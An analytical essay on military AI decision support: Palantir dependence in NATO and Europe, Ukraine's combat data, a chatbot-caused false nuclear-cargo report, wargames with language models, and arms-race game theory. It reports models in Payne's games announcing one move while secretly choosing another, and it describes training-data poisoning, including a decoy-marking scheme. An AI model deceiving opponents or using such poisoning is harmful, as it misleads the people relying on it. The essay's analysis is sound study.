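A buyer gets a working system early but depends on the company that maintains it, and on that company's government. Europeans became more worried about this dependence in October 2026, when Ukraine reported restrictions on its use of Starshield, the military satellite service of the American company SpaceX. Terminals stopped working on fast-moving platforms, which hampered Ukraine's interceptor drones. Palantir responded that NATO's system has no "kill switch" (Gray, 2026, *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system*).

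The company may be right, but its answer covers only the most abrupt way of losing a system. Unlike a satellite terminal, software on NATO's own computers can keep running if the supplier leaves, but it would slowly get worse. As an invented example, suppose the platform draws on 100 data feeds and a different three change format each month. Without engineers to repair the connections, NATO would lose 36 feeds in a year, and it would also miss security updates. Such a gradual decline would give a government time to find a replacement, if one existed.

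Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French officer who leads NATO's work on modernising its forces, told Politico that, as far as he knew, Palantir had no competitor, according to *Țările europene din NATO vor să devină „suverane AI” față de SUA*, a Romanian summary of the interview. He treats reliance on a single supplier, trust in foreign computing infrastructure and control over data as separate problems. NATO can reduce its reliance on one supplier by insisting on systems that work with competitors' products. Europe can do less about infrastructure for now, because it makes no high-performance chips and lacks large cloud services. Vandier therefore wants European governments to start by making sure that they own their data and decide who sees it.

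NATO has already followed part of this advice, since its version of Maven can run models from France's Mistral and America's Meta. If one developer withdrew its model, for example after a dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon, NATO could switch to another developer's. It would still need Palantir's platform, which connects the models to the map and the data.

A state that wants control over its data may also restrict who can work on the system. In April 2026 Thomas Daum, the head of cyber defence in the German armed forces, ruled out contracts with Palantir for the time being and said it was "simply inconceivable at the moment" to give industry staff access to the national database, according to Reuters' *Germany's military shuns Palantir for now, cyber chief tells Handelsblatt* (2026). His objection would also apply to a German contractor's engineers, so buying European software would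 not be enough to resolve it.

### Europe's choice between buying and building

European governments differ on how far to rely on American software. Britain's defence ministry signed a three-year agreement with Palantir in 2025. France is building its own platform, Arcadia, from several suppliers' products. Its procurement agency hopes to field a version by mid-2027, according to CNA's *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence*. The Netherlands uses some Palantir software and supported NATO's adoption of Maven, but wants a European replacement within two years.

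Germany plans to deploy a platform in 2027 and has shortlisted European products, leaving out Palantir. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that these products would not match Palantir but could achieve about 80 percent of what Germany needs within a year. That figure is hard to judge without knowing what is missing. Weaker report drafting would be a minor problem, but a system that could not exchange targets with allies would fail at a main purpose of the purchase. Lieutenant General Christian Freuding, Germany's army chief, raised this problem when he said that "we always fight in alliances".

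France would like its neighbours to join Arcadia, or at least not to compete with it, but joining would still leave them dependent on a foreign supplier. Internal German notes obtained by Politico show that Berlin fears replacing its dependence on the United States with dependence on France (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe's Palantir rival has a Berlin problem*). If each large country builds its own platform for this reason, Europe may end up with several small systems whose makers lack Palantir's experience. Derk Boswijk, the Dutch minister for arms procurement, already describes European expertise as "very fragmented".

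### Ukraine's Delta and its combat data

Ukraine built its main system, Delta, during a war, and richer allies cannot buy anything like it elsewhere. Delta is a digital map that shows units the positions of friendly and enemy forces, using reports from drones, satellites and people on the ground. It grew out of the work of Aerorozvidka, a group of volunteer drone and software specialists, and the government approved it for use across the armed forces in February 2023. When a drone crew marks a Russian vehicle, other authorised users can see it and check whether somebody is already attacking it. The defence ministry said in 2025 that its image-recognition software, Avengers, was detecting about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. That figure does not show how many detections were correct or how many were new.

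Ukraine also uses American software, including Palantir's. Its own developers control the map that soldiers use every day, and a foreign company helps with the more demanding analysis.

The same mixture produced the Brave1 Dataroom, which Ukraine's government opened on 20 January 2026 as a secure place to train AI models on data from the front. *Ukraine launches platform for testing AI models based on frontline data* (Hubina, 2026) reports that it runs on Palantir's software. The first datasets contain ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, especially Shahed drones. The datasets cover different weather conditions, times of day and sensors, according to *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence).

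These first datasets are meant to help interceptor drones find and destroy targets by themselves, so the companies are working more on autonomous weapons than on decision support. But the labelled data is the valuable asset, and similar images of tanks or launchers could train software that advises a headquarters.

Foreign governments and companies have asked for access to Ukraine's combat data. Mykhailo Fedorov, who became defence minister in January 2026, called the data one of Ukraine's "cards" in negotiations with other countries, according to OODA Loop's *Ukraine to share wartime combat data with allies to help train AI*. In March he described a platform on which allies could train models without receiving the sensitive data. He claimed the collection included millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to LexisNexis.

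The arrangement protects Ukraine's bargaining position because a partner can train its model on the archive and keep the trained model, but can't take a copy of the data. If relations later worsened, Ukraine could not undo that training, but it could cut off the partner's access to new images. The model would then become less accurate once Russia changed its drones or fielded new decoys. New data therefore gives Ukraine more leverage in negotiations than the archive does.

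The data from Ukraine is most valuable to states that expect to face Russian equipment in similar terrain. Poland or Finland could use it almost directly. Thermal images of Shahed drones over Ukraine would be less useful to Taiwan for finding Chinese landing ships, although Taiwan might still learn how to organise data labelling.

### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan, which fought a four-day conflict in May 2025, have taken different approaches, with India building its own systems. In January 2025 its defence ministry announced Sanjay, a battlefield surveillance system that the army developed with the state-owned company Bharat Electronics for about 24 billion rupees. Sanjay combines data from ground and air sensors, removes duplicates and gives commanders a single picture of the battlefield. The ministry planned to supply it to all operational brigades, divisions and corps by October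 2025. The announcement is good evidence that India was paying for data fusion, but it does not show that Sanjay recommends targets.

Pakistan combines foreign equipment through connections it builds itself. An August 2025 Reuters investigation cited Pakistani officials who said a homemade data link had connected Chinese hardware with a Swedish-made radar aircraft during the fighting. Pakistan claims it succeeded, so its officials have reason to praise the network, and they did not establish that AI contributed to the claimed success. If their description is right, Pakistan could replace one foreign aircraft or radar without losing the whole system, which is close to what Vandier recommends for Europe.

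### Which adoptions the Iran war can explain

The table compares these cases with Russia and Iran. "Earliest date" is the date of the first clear public evidence of a system or plan, which may have begun earlier.

| State or body | Main route | Level of use | Strength of evidence | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Domestic suppliers and open-weight models | Many contracts, likely use in intelligence | Strong on purchases, weak on use in the field | 2023 |
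| NATO headquarters | Purchase from Palantir | Cleared for routine use in June 2026 | Strong on installation, weak on results | March 2025 |
| Ukraine | Own system with American software | Daily use in combat | Strong on use, weaker on accuracy | 2023 for Delta, January 2026 for the Dataroom |
| Britain | Purchase from Palantir | Three-year agreement | Fairly strong on the purchase, weak on use | 2025 |
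| France | Domestic platform with several suppliers | In development | Official's statements | 2026 |
| Germany | European products on a shortlist | None chosen yet | One official and one unnamed source | 2026 |
| Netherlands | Some Palantir software, European replacement planned | Partial use | Minister's statements | Unclear |
| India | Domestic system | Rollout planned for 2025 | Ministry's announcement | January 2025 |
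| Pakistan | Foreign equipment with a domestic data link | Reported use in combat, role of AI unknown | Weak, officials' claims | May 2025 |
| Russia | Domestic and volunteer tools, some foreign parts | Routine use for artillery, wider system uncertain | Fairly strong on artillery, weak on the wider system | 2023 |
| Iran | Public data and foreign commercial services | Reported use in intelligence | Weak | Unclear |

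The war began on 28 February 2026, so it cannot have caused NATO's or Britain's purchase, Delta, Sanjay, Pakistan's data link, Russia's artillery software, or the PLA's contracts and DeepSeek tenders of 2023 to 2025. Even the Dataroom opened 39 days before the first strikes.

Earlier demonstrations may have influenced some of these decisions. Vandier said that NATO had wanted something "off the shelf" that the United States was already using. By the time NATO signed, the war in Ukraine had given it three years of evidence. The Iran war may also have sped up existing programmes. As with Russia, the evidence for this would be a later change in funding, schedule or requirements, ideally one that officials linked to the war.

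The timing fits better for France and Germany, since the evidence for their current plans dates from after the war began. But their officials mostly talk about dependence on American companies, not the speed of American targeting. The interview with Vandier appeared while President Trump was threatening to punish NATO members that did not help him against Iran. The war may therefore have increased interest in Maven while giving some allies another reason to avoid it.

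China is the most important case, but still an uncertain one. In July 2026, five months after the war began, Xi called for wider military use of AI and autonomous technology, but he had already told the Communist Party's congress in 2017 to speed up the development of military AI. Comparing PLA tenders from before and after February 2026 would be more informative than another speech, particularly if the later tenders included new requests for a single targeting platform or for software that checks the age of target records.

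## How crises change when rivals both rely on AI advice

As far as outsiders can tell, the United States had far better decision-support software than Iran in 2026. In a crisis with China or Russia, staffs on both sides would probably use such software. Each side would have to catch its own system's mistakes while guessing what the other system was showing rival commanders.

There is no public record of a crisis in which both rivals relied on AI advice. The closest case is a false alarm over a Chinese cargo ship, in which only the American side is known to have used AI.

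### The Chinese ship

In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed that a false report about nuclear components had gone out to units across the US military in the spring. They cited four unnamed people, and the later press accounts all rely on their article.

An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, which came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and found the mistake.

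The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst gave the chatbot a mix of intercepted signals and public information, but Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* reports that the chatbot combined the two. If the chatbot did, the analyst may never have read the intercepts behind its answer.

The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. An officer may treat a chatbot's answer on a screen as a guess, but the same answer in the standard format looks like the work of people who checked their sources.

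CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. It did not say what the ship was really carrying or where it was going, so nobody has shown that the supposed components were meant for Iran. The Pentagon did not comment. Three Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate, but Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish the failure.

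One source's claim that the incident "almost started a war" is also hard to assess. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks until a search in Saudi Arabia found none. China protested but did not fight. So false intelligence about Chinese cargo occurred before chatbots existed, and it need not lead to war. But China had agreed to that search, and an armed boarding during a regional war would have been considerably more dangerous.

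### When both headquarters have the software

If the boarding had gone ahead, Chinese leaders would have had to interpret it quickly. A Chinese headquarters might have had software that matched the American movements to the start of a blockade. Its staff could not have known that an analyst's chatbot had caused the operation, and the Americans would not have known what the Chinese software was recommending.

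Faster software can give leaders more time to decide if only their side has it. Suppose a president must respond to a warning within 60 minutes and the staff needs 50 to prepare, which leaves 10 for the decision. Software that cuts the preparation to 10 minutes leaves 50. But if the rival's own software lets it attack within 15 minutes, the president has only 5 minutes to decide, less than before either side had the software.

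Some of this pressure already exists without a comparable rival. Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the American targeting process now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding. Joseph Chapa, a researcher in applied ethics quoted by Wattan News Agency, says armed forces use these systems to speed up decisions but have to slow down to make sure the results are accurate.

Rivals may also get the same wrong answer from their AI systems. Russian developers adapt open-weight models from Mistral and Meta, and NATO's version of Maven can run models from the same two companies. Suppose a tanker explodes by accident in a strait where both sides have warships, and each side's software has a 5 percent chance of labelling the explosion an attack by the other. Both systems will be wrong in 0.25 percent of such accidents (0.05 × 0.05) if they err independently, but in 5 percent,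 or twenty times as often, if they share a flaw and always err together.

The shared flaw would reduce the share of accidents in which at least one side was wrong from 9.75 percent to 5 percent. But both sides would be wrong together, so neither headquarters would have a correct analysis with which to calm the other. Real systems' errors are probably only partly shared, since each state adds its own data.

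The effect of a shared error depends on whether officers accept it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment on automation bias with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft, some with advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most. The results also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

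If officers behave similarly, a short training course could make them more vulnerable than no course. But the participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers. The experiment also tested advice on identifying an aircraft, which is much simpler than judging what an enemy government intends.

Newer studies of language models have found similar effects. Defense One (2026) describes a Wharton study which found that users spent less and less time checking a model's results, and relied on its judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". A Princeton study found that chatbots that flatter their users give them false confidence and reinforce what they already believe. An analyst who suspects that a ship is carrying weapons parts therefore needs a tool that offers counterarguments.

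AI advice could also lead governments to misread each other's signals. A state may move an aircraft carrier closer to a rival to show resolve, with no intention of attacking. The rival's software, trained on past wars, could classify the move as preparation for a strike. The rival might then disperse its missiles, which the first state's software could classify as a threat. This is a version of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and prompt them to respond. The dilemma is much older than AI, but with fast systems on both sides, the rivals could go through several rounds of moves and responses before either government has discussed the first.

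A government could benefit from appearing to have less control over its machines. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) found in experiments that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible, because people have less opportunity to back out. A state that used such systems to deter its enemy would also make its own false alarms more dangerous.

### Forged and poisoned data

An enemy can interfere with a decision-support system by forging its data. In June 2021 somebody faked the transponder tracks of a British and a Dutch warship so that both appeared to approach the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. H. I. Sutton reported for USNI News that webcams showed the ships still in port in Odesa. A system that relied on transponder data alone could have shown a Russian commander two NATO warships a few kilometres from his base, though comparing the tracks with the webcam images could have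 exposed the forgery.

Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker puts false or malicious examples into a model's training data so that it later gives wrong answers. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found in 2025 that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in language models of very different sizes. The models produced gibberish when a prompt contained a certain phrase, a simple fault that any user would notice. Making a model underrate one kind of missile launcher would be harder, and the experiment does not show that 250 documents would be enough.

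Military training data may be easier to protect than web text because fewer people can add to it. But Russia collects its data from thousands of drone crews, and an enemy could influence what they film. If the enemy put the same unusual marking on hundreds of decoys, a model trained on the footage could learn to treat vehicles with that marking as decoys. The enemy could then paint the same marking on real launchers. The developers could catch this only if they knew which vehicles in their footage were decoys.

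Forgery is particularly dangerous in a two-sided crisis because a third party might carry it out. A small group that wanted two large states to fight could fake an attack by one on the other, and both would be responding to something neither had done. Staff who discovered they had been fooled might also dismiss the next warning, even if it was real.

### What models do in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) describes the first widely cited test of language models in charge of countries. In each simulation, eight copies of the same model each governed a fictional nation and chose daily from actions ranging from negotiations to nuclear strikes. All five models tested escalated in patterns that were hard to predict, and some did so even from a neutral starting situation. In rare cases, they launched nuclear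 weapons. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now very old.

Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with people, which such simulations usually don't do. They gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to language models and to more than 100 national security experts playing in teams. The models agreed with the experts on many broad choices but were more aggressive and changed their answers more when the scenario changed. They also responded in much the same way whether they were told the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths, although that difference should affect what a team does.

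In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had later models play a much longer game, setting GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

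| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it crossed the tactical nuclear threshold | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7% |

The wins exclude games in which a model played itself. At least one side crossed the tactical threshold in 95 percent of the games. Payne treats this as use of tactical nuclear weapons, but the figure may overstate their use because his escalation ladder ranks a threat to attack the enemy's homeland above a battlefield strike. A side that only made the threat would also have crossed the threshold. Threats rarely worked, and opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear-level moves.

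Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than any other model's. In games without a deadline, it was restrained and lost all four against other models, which learned that they could safely pressure it. With a deadline, it crossed the tactical threshold in every game. In one, it stayed restrained for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear campaign on the last turn. Only Gemini chose all-out war; both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from a rule that occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one.

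That accident rule is perhaps the part of the design most relevant to the case of the Chinese ship. Accidents happened in 86 percent of games, and only the side that had one knew it was an accident. Models sometimes planned to exploit the fear that their own accident had caused. A government that had just sent armed men onto a foreign ship because of a chatbot's error might explain the mistake, but the other government would still have to decide whether to believe it.

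The course of a crisis also depends on which models the rivals use. In a scenario about defending an alliance, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. In the same scenario, a game between Claude and Gemini reached threats of strategic nuclear attack and finished in 16 turns. Two states with cautious models might therefore have a calmer crisis than two states with aggressive ones. But a state could not be sure which model its rival was using, and GPT-5.2's record against the other models suggests that caution on one side alone may invite pressure from the other.

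### Why a simulated president is not a staff tool

Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. In his games, though, the model's choice was final. In a real headquarters, a model might draft three options for a colonel, who shows two to a general, who advises a president. Each person can reject the advice, and most fear nuclear war in a way that no model has been shown to. Automation bias and haste weaken this human check, but the games included no humans, so they can't measure how much.

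The prompts also influenced how the models played. Payne gave the leaders personalities, including one who was unpredictable and tolerant of risk, which may partly explain why Gemini wrote so much about the value of seeming unpredictable. One scenario included a warning to the rising power that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited that warning as a reason to press its advantage. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. Only 12 games had deadlines, so a few different outcomes would have changed the win rates considerably.

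Changing the prompts can also make models less likely to escalate. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes two simple, non-technical interventions that substantially reduced escalation in an existing wargame. This suggests that careful users can limit escalation, and it weakens any claim that language models are inherently aggressive. But a model's behaviour in a crisis may then depend on a few sentences that a staff officer wrote months earlier and that the rival will never see.

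Payne did not have people play his game, so it is unclear whether human players would have used fewer nuclear weapons under the same rules. A better test of decision support would put officers in charge on both sides and randomly give AI advice to neither side, one side or both. If games with two advised teams escalated more often than games with one, the interaction between the systems would be a likely cause. This experiment would need many teams of scarce experts, which is probably one reason researchers use models instead.

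### How AI advice could make crises safer

Better warning is the strongest argument that these systems could reduce the risk of war. Suppose that one in every 1,000 suspicious troop movements is a real preparation for attack. Software catches 99 percent of the real ones but also raises an alarm for 1 percent of the harmless ones. The probability that an alarm is real is then:

(0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

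If better software cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent, leaders would face roughly a tenth as many false alarms. But the probability that a given alarm was real would rise only to about 0.50, and staff used to a reliable system might be less ready to doubt it.

In September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites registered sunlight reflected from clouds as American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would begin with more than five missiles. A modern system trained on such reflections might not have raised the alarm. But it would help less with kinds of error missing from its training data, and someone like Petrov would still have to notice that the warning made no sense.

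Software could also help people who are exhausted or frightened. After three nights without sleep, an officer may forget that a rival holds the same exercise every autumn, while a program can bring up the record in seconds. Models don't get tired, but Payne's results are a reason not to assume that they are steady under pressure. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the scenario had a deadline.

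Using AI models to rehearse before a crisis may be safer. Payne suggests that models could play thousands of games to test alliances and look for ways deterrence might fail, which would be far too expensive with human experts. Planners would have time to throw out bad results. They would first need to know where the models differ from human leaders, or they might prepare for an enemy who behaves differently from the real one.

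During a crisis, a language model could quickly draft more courses of action than a tired staff would think of, but it is less certain that these would include a way to de-escalate. Payne's ladder had eight conciliatory options, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in 21 games. A staff could easily address this by requiring every list of options to include at least one concession. A concession helped end the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, when John F. Kennedy secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

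## Why restraint is said to be unstable, and the replies

Two rivals that feared a crisis between fast AI systems could agree on limits, such as keeping AI out of nuclear warning or setting a minimum time for approving each target. Many officials and scholars doubt such restraint could last, because each government would have reason to cheat even if the agreement made both safer.

### The argument and who makes it

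Restraint is said to be unstable because decision-support software gives an armed force an advantage that a rival can also gain in secret. Software has no silo or shipyard for a satellite to photograph. A state that falls behind may lose a war, so on this argument each state does best to adopt the software whatever the others do.

This reasoning became American policy seven weeks before the war with Iran. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how far an AI system does what its users intend. One of the seven projects he launched, Agent Network, covers decision support from campaign planning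 to the strike. He also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model* (2026) says the strategy is based on the belief that whoever learns and fields systems fastest wins.

People who regret the AI race often also describe restraint as unstable. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that international law obliges states to regulate AI, maintains that no state can slow the race alone. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) goes further, claiming that AI is less suited to arms control than any successful past case on all eight dimensions it compares, including the number of possible adopters, the difficulty of verification and the lack of substitutes. Its central claim is that a state cannot stop military AI without also stopping economic AI, which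 would ruin the state's productivity.

That seems true of a ban on language models but not of a rule against using them for one military task. If two governments agreed to keep AI out of nuclear warning systems, a bank could still use its chatbot. *The Tragedy of Productivity* also relies on the drone war in Ukraine, where no authority could enforce restraint during the fighting. But holding back a useful weapon is hardest during a war, so this case cannot show what two rivals at peace could agree to.

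States can hide how they use these systems more easily than they can hide acquiring them, so the claim that rivals can adopt them unseen is only partly right. NATO announced its purchase of Maven, India announced Sanjay, and many Chinese military offices seek AI tools through public tenders. Outsiders know much less about how a headquarters uses its software, such as whether an officer has ten minutes or ten seconds to approve a target. A platform with 50,000 users would be hard to hide, but a state could probably break a rule on approval times for years before anyone noticed.

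### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists usually present the argument as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on military strategy at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The table shows one state's payoffs, using conventional illustrative numbers.

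| | Rival holds back | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **State adopts** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

If the rival holds back, a state gets 5 (temptation, T) by adopting and 3 (reward, R) by holding back. If the rival adopts, the state gets 1 (punishment, P) by adopting and 0 (sucker, S) by holding back. Both states therefore adopt and get 1 each, although both could have had 3. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S lead to the same result.

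*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI models, includes one about limits on autonomous weapons that takes this form. A defence minister's best outcome is to speed up while the rival respects the limit, and mutual restraint gives both sides a "solid but not dominant position". These rankings are assumptions built into the scenario, so it illustrates the theory but is not evidence that real ministers think this way.

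*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a similar result from a formula in which a state's security equals its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures rivalry. If ψ is 1 and the rival gains 10 units of capability while the state pauses for safety, the state loses 10 units of security. The formula gives the state no direct benefit from being safe. The paper justifies this by treating defeat as an immediate danger and misaligned AI as a later one, which is a reasonable guess about many governments. But a reader who thinks governments also fear their own software's mistakes has no reason to accept the conclusion.

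### How long cheating stays hidden

States deal with their rivals repeatedly, so a state that cheats may lose the other's cooperation later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician John Nash made this point in comments on Flood and Dresher's draft. He described a strategy, now called "grim", in which a player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever.

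Suppose both states play grim, but each needs k rounds to discover that the other has cheated. Let δ (delta) be the weight a government gives to the next round compared with this one. It is 1 for a government that cares equally about both and 0 for one that ignores the future. A state that always keeps the agreement gets:

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

A state that cheats gets T for k rounds, until the other discovers it, and P from then on:

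T(1 − δ^k) / (1 − δ) + Pδ^k / (1 − δ)

Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ T − δ^k(T − P), which rearranges to:

δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With the payoffs above, the right-hand side is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. If cheating is detected after one round, restraint holds only if a government gives the next round at least half the weight of the current one. If detection takes four rounds, the minimum weight is the fourth root of 0.5, about 0.84. Raising T, the payoff for cheating, to 11 makes restraint harder to sustain, because the right-hand side rises to (11 − 3) / (11 − 1) = 0.8.

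| Rounds before discovery | Minimum δ if T = 5 | Minimum δ if T = 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

Suppose a round lasts one year and a government sees a 30 percent chance each year of a war that would end the agreement. If it counts everything after the war as worth nothing, and otherwise values next year as much as this one, its δ is 0.7. It will keep the agreement if the other side can discover cheating within a year. If discovery takes two years, the weight falls to 0.7², or 0.49, and cheating becomes slightly better. If T is 11, cheating is better even when it is discovered within a year. Restraint is therefore least stable between states that expect to fight soon, which are also the states that need it most.

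Detecting violations faster makes an agreement more stable even if the states' aims don't change, but states have good reasons to resist inspection. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control is the difficulty of designing monitoring that shows compliance without revealing military weaknesses. For example, an inspector checking how a headquarters approves targets might well see the targets themselves.

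The loser's payoff, S, does not appear in the condition because a cheater gains T however much the victim suffers, but S matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to trust its rival in the first place. With T = 11, two states that took turns cheating would average 5.5 each, more than the 3 they get from holding back. A defence ministry would not accept being defenceless every other year, so the example helps show the effect of temptation but does not describe two armies realistically.

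Economists use the same method to study firms that keep prices high without an open agreement. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) finds that two identical firms need a δ of at least 0.5 to sustain this, three need 0.67, and n firms need 1 − 1/n. Cheating becomes more tempting as the group grows because each firm has less of the market to lose and more to take from the others. It also becomes more tempting when firms expect new competitors, since they would lose their high profits anyway. Both findings suggest that diffusion makes restraint harder. If Washington and Beijing expected many other states to download the same models, each would lose less by breaking an agreement between the two of them. The exact thresholds do not carry over, however, because armies do not divide a market.

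### Attack, defence and what a rival can see

Two states that only want to be safe can sometimes arm without frightening each other. Jervis (1978) explains in *Cooperation under the security dilemma* that this depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether a state preparing to defend itself looks different from one preparing to attack.

| | Preparations look the same | Preparations look different |
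|---|---|---|
| **Attack is easier** | Very dangerous, because a state that wants safety must arm like an aggressor | A peaceful state can show its intentions, but an aggressor still has good chances |
| **Defence is easier** | States alarm each other, but each can be fairly safe | Safest, because a state can protect itself without threatening others |

Decision support does not clearly favour attack or defence. The opening strikes on Iran show how it can help an attacker with a prepared list of fixed sites. In Ukraine, software that passes drone sightings to artillery helps whichever side is defending, because attacking troops must leave cover and move. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* gives the machine gun as an earlier example of a technology with both effects. The gun helped attackers when only they had it, but produced the stalemate of the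 First World War when both sides had it along with barbed wire.

Fast targeting probably favours attack most when the target state keeps its important weapons in a few known places. A government with 50 missiles in fixed silos might fear that a rival's software could plan a strike on all of them in an afternoon. It could put them on trucks, which would make it safer without threatening anyone, or plan to launch them at the first warning, which would make a false alarm much more dangerous.

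Defensive software is nearly impossible to tell from offensive software. A map of enemy rocket launchers is equally useful for answering an attack and for starting one, and switching between the two may take only a new target list. A rival can see some of the forces around the software, such as long-range missiles and refuelling aircraft, and where they are stationed, which is better evidence of a state's intentions than the software itself. Decision support therefore belongs in the left-hand column of the table, and its row depends largely on the forces that use it.

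Technology that gives attackers a growing advantage need not make states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. In the model, states do best when defence has a strong advantage, because a small army can then keep the peace. As attack gets easier, their welfare first falls and then partly recovers.

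### Cutting safety to win

A race can also affect how carefully each side builds its systems. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

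A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success to be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and one of them cuts its safety level by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

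εse / μ = ε / n, so s = μ / (en)

If the result is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. The next table sets μ at 1 and compares this case with one in which all the teams know each other's capabilities.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk of disaster, capabilities unknown | Risk of disaster, capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

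More teams and more enmity increase the risk, and so, more surprisingly, does knowledge of rivals' progress. When the leading team knows that a rival is just behind, it cuts safety to stay ahead, and close races are common enough to raise the average risk. This complicates the case for openness between rivals. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, extended this work to a dangerous military technology and found that information can raise or lower the risk, because states may learn that they are close together or far apart. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

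Decision support differs from the technology in the original model because one state's success does not end the competition. A state that fields a poor targeting system this year can field a better one next year. There is still pressure to cut testing. Hegseth's strategy created a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by law. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying that barriers in testing and evaluation are "now treated as operational risks".

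Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the department measures success by the rate of adoption rather than by reliability. This is slightly unfair, because Hegseth also asked for measures of each system's effect on missions. However, he ordered monthly reports on speed but no comparable reports on errors, and officials tend to work on the number their superiors check every month.

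### If mutual restraint is the best outcome

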